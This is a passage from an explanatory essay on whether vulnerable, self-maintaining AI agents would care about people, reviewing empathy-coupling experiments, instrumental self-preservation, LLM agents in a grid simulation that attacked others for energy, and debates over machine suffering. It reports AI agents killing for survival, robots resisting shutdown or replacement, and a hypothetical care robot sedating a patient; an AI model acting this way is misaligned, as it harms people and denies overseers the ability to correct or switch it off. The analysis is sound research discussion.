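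Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio saw an advantage in this when they proposed soft, vulnerable robots in 2019. They expected such a robot's basic values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). But according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), they also suggested two rules for the robot: feel good and feel empathy. A robot might discover for itself what makes it feel good, but designers will have to build in the empathy rule unless empathy somehow follows from that.

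### From vulnerability to empathy

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue that AI will be safe for people only if it is both vulnerable and fully empathic. They object that existing work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising emotions and performing a suitable response, which leaves out feeling and encourages sociopathic behaviour. A swindler can read his victims' feelings accurately and still cheat them. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable quotes Damasio's view that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

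Crable describes one way to do this, in which programmers would give the AI internal variables that stand for its health and that undesired actions would disrupt. But the programmers would then have to decide which actions are undesired. If they made lying lower the AI's health, this would be an ordinary penalty for lying, described as a loss of health.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive concern for others without such a penalty. An agent with a body can suffer damage, some of it irreversible, so it has to maintain itself. Over a long period, the best way to do that is to keep its options open, which the paper measures as empowerment. Other agents can add to or reduce those options. For instance, two robots on a remote mission might be able to repair each other's arms but not their own, so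 each would have a reason to keep the other working.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that a vulnerable agent could be on a "slippery slope" towards caring for others. Such an agent controls even its own body imperfectly, so its control does not sharply separate it from everything else. It may therefore come to treat a partner that is reliable and well coordinated with it as an extension of itself, and look after the partner accordingly.

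The argument works best for partners who are useful, but people who need care are often the ones who can offer least in return. Christov-Moore and colleagues want robots to look after old people. A patient with advanced dementia can do very little for a robot, so the robot would gain little by keeping her well. The idea of an extended self does not help her much either, because she is neither reliable nor well coordinated with the robot.

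Evidence from animals also gives the argument only limited support. A mosquito is as mortal as a dog and easier to harm, but it does not care about people. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that solitary species may be worse off than they would be if they cooperated. Even if that is true, many of these species have lasted for millions of years without evolving to cooperate.

They also argue that an agent that has learned that some losses are permanent should become cautious about drastic actions in general, which are what people most fear from powerful AI. This argument does not depend on the usefulness of others. But a loss can be permanent for one party and not for another. A stranger's death, unlike the robot's own destruction, might leave all of a robot's options open, so a robot that was cautious only about its own future could be reckless with other people's.

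### Agents that share food

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested whether agents with bodily needs would help one another. They took the idea from capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extended the work.

In the simplest environment, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At every step the Possessor either eats the food, which makes its own energy high, or passes it, which makes the Partner's energy high. If an agent with high energy does not get the food, its energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent is fed. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

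The Possessor earns homeostatic reward by reducing its drive. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- **Neither.** The Possessor senses only its own energy, and only its own energy affects its drive.
- **Observing.** It also senses the Partner's energy, but its drive is unchanged.
- **Coupled.** It does not sense the Partner's energy separately, but half of the Partner's drive is added to its own.
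- **Both.** It senses the Partner's energy and is coupled to it.

With their settings, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry.

| Possessor's choice | Its own drive next, on average | Partner's drive next | Coupled drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Passes the food | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

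An uncoupled Possessor that is already full still does better by eating the food, even if it senses the Partner's hunger, because passing the food exposes it to a small risk of hunger. A coupled Possessor does much better by passing the food.

In the first two conditions, the learning agents rarely passed food and the runs stayed short. Coupled agents kept both parties fed for long periods. Those that could not sense the Partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could sense it were more likely to pass food when the Partner needed it.

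Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments, where only coupled agents learned to help. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other fed it.

In the next experiment, the Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy, and the Possessor learned to read expressions by practising on its own expressions. In the row of squares, runs in the observing condition lasted about 350 steps on average. A Partner that started exactly on target and never ate would have lasted 333, so observation alone barely helped. Runs lasted 2,147 steps on average with coupling alone and more than 2,600 when the Possessor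 could also observe.

This method of reading others relies on the agents being alike, and both turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot that learned how it looks when its own battery is low would not learn from that how a person in pain looks. It could learn this from examples of people, as language models have, but it would then recognise suffering without the shared bodily experience that was supposed to matter.

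### Who supplied the concern?

The agents in all four conditions had the same needs, and half of them let their partners starve, so having needs of its own is not enough to make an agent care about another. The coupling made the difference, and Yoshida and Man built it in. In 2024 they called it a "hypothetical" term and concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. Because reward is a fall in drive, adding half of the Partner's drive rewards the Possessor half as much for the Partner's relief as for its own. If they had subtracted it instead, the Possessor would have been rewarded when the Partner got hungrier.

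A concern for people isn't less the agent's own just because it came from outside, but designers who want a machine that cares about people can't rely on vulnerability to produce that concern.

The experiments are weaker evidence against the idea that cooperation benefits an agent in the long run. In the field, either agent could have an accident and need rescue, so each stood to gain from having a living, helpful partner. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted rewards by 1% per step of delay, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. There was also no separate penalty for the end of a run. Agents this short-sighted could hardly have discovered the long-term benefits that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. A fairer test would be whether uncoupled agents with much longer horizons begin to rescue each other.

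Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a controller small enough to inspect completely, which plans ahead but does not learn. It too never helped when it had access to its partner's state without coupling. With coupling, it passed the food and ended with less energy (0.54 instead of 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1), while its partner ended with more (0.44 instead of 0.19). The controller stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it false information about the partner. When living and moving used up energy faster, the controller did not help at any coupling strength Sanyal tried.

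Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a reward for helping, because the partner's distress enters the agent's regulation of its own body before the agent plans. The mechanism does differ, but the agent in this model helps because its designer has made it misjudge its own needs. The partner's hunger makes the agent respond as if it were short of energy itself, which it is not. By the enactive definition, the partner's meal is not good for the agent, since it leaves the agent with less to live on.

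Coupling could also go wrong in a more capable agent. If another's distress raises an agent's drive, the agent can lower the drive by relieving the distress or by no longer detecting it. People sometimes do the latter when they cross the street to avoid a beggar. None of Yoshida and Man's agents could look away, but a care robot might be able to, or it might sedate an unhappy patient until she stopped looking unhappy. The robot would then detect less distress even as the patient's condition got worse, a mismatch like the one in the light-seeking robot whose value signal drifted.

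### Survival as an end and as a means

An agent that values its own survival needs energy, materials and repairs, and it may have to compete with people for them. It could harm people without being hostile to them. The uncoupled Possessor was not hostile to its Partner, but it gained more from eating each meal than from passing it on. Such an agent might also resist being switched off, as Guckelsberger and Salge expected of a robot that protects its empowerment.

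Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of agent on this point. Shared priorities also do not guarantee agreement, since two people who need the same bottle of water to survive may fight over it.

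Survival can matter to an agent in two ways, which call for different precautions. On the enactive account, an organism values survival as an end in itself, but an agent can also seek survival as a means to something else. A robot that has to water a garden can't do so if someone dismantles it, so it has a reason to avoid being dismantled even if it doesn't otherwise value its existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable system such a reason.

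One could in principle tell a robot that cares only about its garden from one that values its own existence by offering a replacement. If a better watering robot is ready to take over, the first should let itself be scrapped, while the second should object. Designers can also weaken the first robot's motive to preserve itself by changing its goal, for instance by having it water the garden only until someone tells it to stop. They can't do this with a machine whose need to keep going comes from how it is made.

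But while the garden is dry and no replacement is available, the first robot may defend itself as stubbornly as the second. Giving machines no needs of their own therefore doesn't remove the problem. Having needs doesn't always create it, either. On the enactive view, a bacterium has as much at stake as anything can, but it poses no threat to the person holding the bleach because it can't plan to stop her. The danger comes from combining a reason to survive, of either kind, with the ability to understand what threatens survival and act on that understanding.

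### Language models that kill for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Takashi Ikegami, who had earlier helped to make the moving cell, and Atsushi Masumori looked for such behaviour in existing models. They placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid and did not instruct them to survive. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1. A food source supplied 50, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

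Masumori and Ikegami started two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They repeated the experiment after adding one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure beyond a zone of deadly poison.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the order through poison |
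|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |

All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five out of six trials, and in one out of six when it was told about the game. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of the ordinary trials. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may act differently.

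The table doesn't suggest one underlying drive, although Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of genuine survival instincts. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into deadly poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, yet it usually refused the poison. Refusing was not clearly a choice of survival over the task, either, because an agent that wanted only the treasure would also have had little reason to go in. The models that always obeyed advanced only 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 when the path was safe, so the poison probably killed most of them before they reached the treasure.

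The instructions also contained cues for a story about survival. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they would die without energy and mentioned killing others as a way to get it. They gave each agent a status report with its age in "steps survived" and a list of its descendants, and asked it to describe its thoughts and feelings. In preliminary tests, they changed "attack and kill" to milder wording and saw similar behaviour, but the other cues remained.

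Masumori and Ikegami explain that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which the models learned in training. This is plausible, and it is also why the behaviour does not show that the models have values of their own. When a character called Agent0 runs out of energy, nothing happens to GPT-4o, which can produce the next character's moves just as well as the last one's. A novelist who isn't hungry can likewise write convincingly about a starving sailor. Masumori and Ikegami also mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, but these also leave it unclear whether anything is at stake for the system.

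An agent in charge of real equipment that acts out the part of a desperate survivor could harm people just as much even if it has nothing to lose. But the remedy depends on whether it does. Adding a single sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour considerably, and developers can train a model to play a different part, but neither measure would stop a cell from needing food.

Masumori and Ikegami think that survival pressure could keep AI in line with human values, because agents that cooperated with society would gain resources and support. Like an employer's wages, this incentive works only as long as the agents depend on people for what they need. An agent that could get its own electricity and repairs would no longer have to cooperate.

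### Agents that people could harm

If things can go badly for an agent, its makers may have created something they can harm. The harm would be most troubling if the agent could suffer.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger fears that conscious machines could bring about suffering on an enormous scale. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he therefore called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. In a Sentience Institute interview, *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should "always err on the side of caution".

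The ban would directly affect some research in this field. Solms and colleagues, for example, think their agent may feel something when an event merely pushes it away from its preferred state. If they are right, they could hurt it by running the program and leaving its needs unmet. By the same standard, Yoshida and Man's agents would probably not count as able to feel. Solms and colleagues require an agent to have several distinct needs and be uncertain about them, but each of Yoshida and Man's agents has one need and senses it directly.

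A designer might hope to build an agent that protects itself as if it felt pain, but without the suffering. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about this idea. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of the field, describes a related proposal for conscious machines whose experience would resemble the meditative states of Buddhist tradition. That might be kinder to the machine, but if it became so serene that its own destruction did not trouble it, it would lack the self-concern that Jonas thought essential to having values.

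*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument for a ban unsound and attributes it to a category error, the mistake of applying to one kind of thing a description that fits only another. The objection is reasonable against the worry that a disk drive has feelings. It is weaker against Metzinger, who is asking about machines that do not exist yet, and weakest for machines built to resemble organisms. Whether "suffering" could apply to those machines is the question in dispute, and a point about categories is not enough to settle it.

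In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Like Jaeger, he stresses that living things have no software separate from their hardware, and he adds that some neurons seem to fire to clear away their own waste. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he connects experience with the way living things constantly regenerate themselves. According to the abstract in Cambridge University Press' *Call for commentary proposals*, he concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

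On Seth's view, there is little reason to worry that today's language models suffer, but considerable reason to worry that a machine meeting the enactive conditions would, because the features that would make its values its own are the ones he associates with consciousness. He thinks creating conscious AI is a bad idea in any case. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine might have them without being alive, and avoiding artificial life would not be enough to avoid artificial suffering.

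Seth also warns that if people grant rights to AI systems, they may be unable to turn those systems off even when the systems act against human interests. The conflict would be greatest for a self-maintaining machine, because switching it off would destroy it. If the machine could also suffer, or wanted to go on living, destroying it to protect people would need the kind of justification that people expect for killing an animal.
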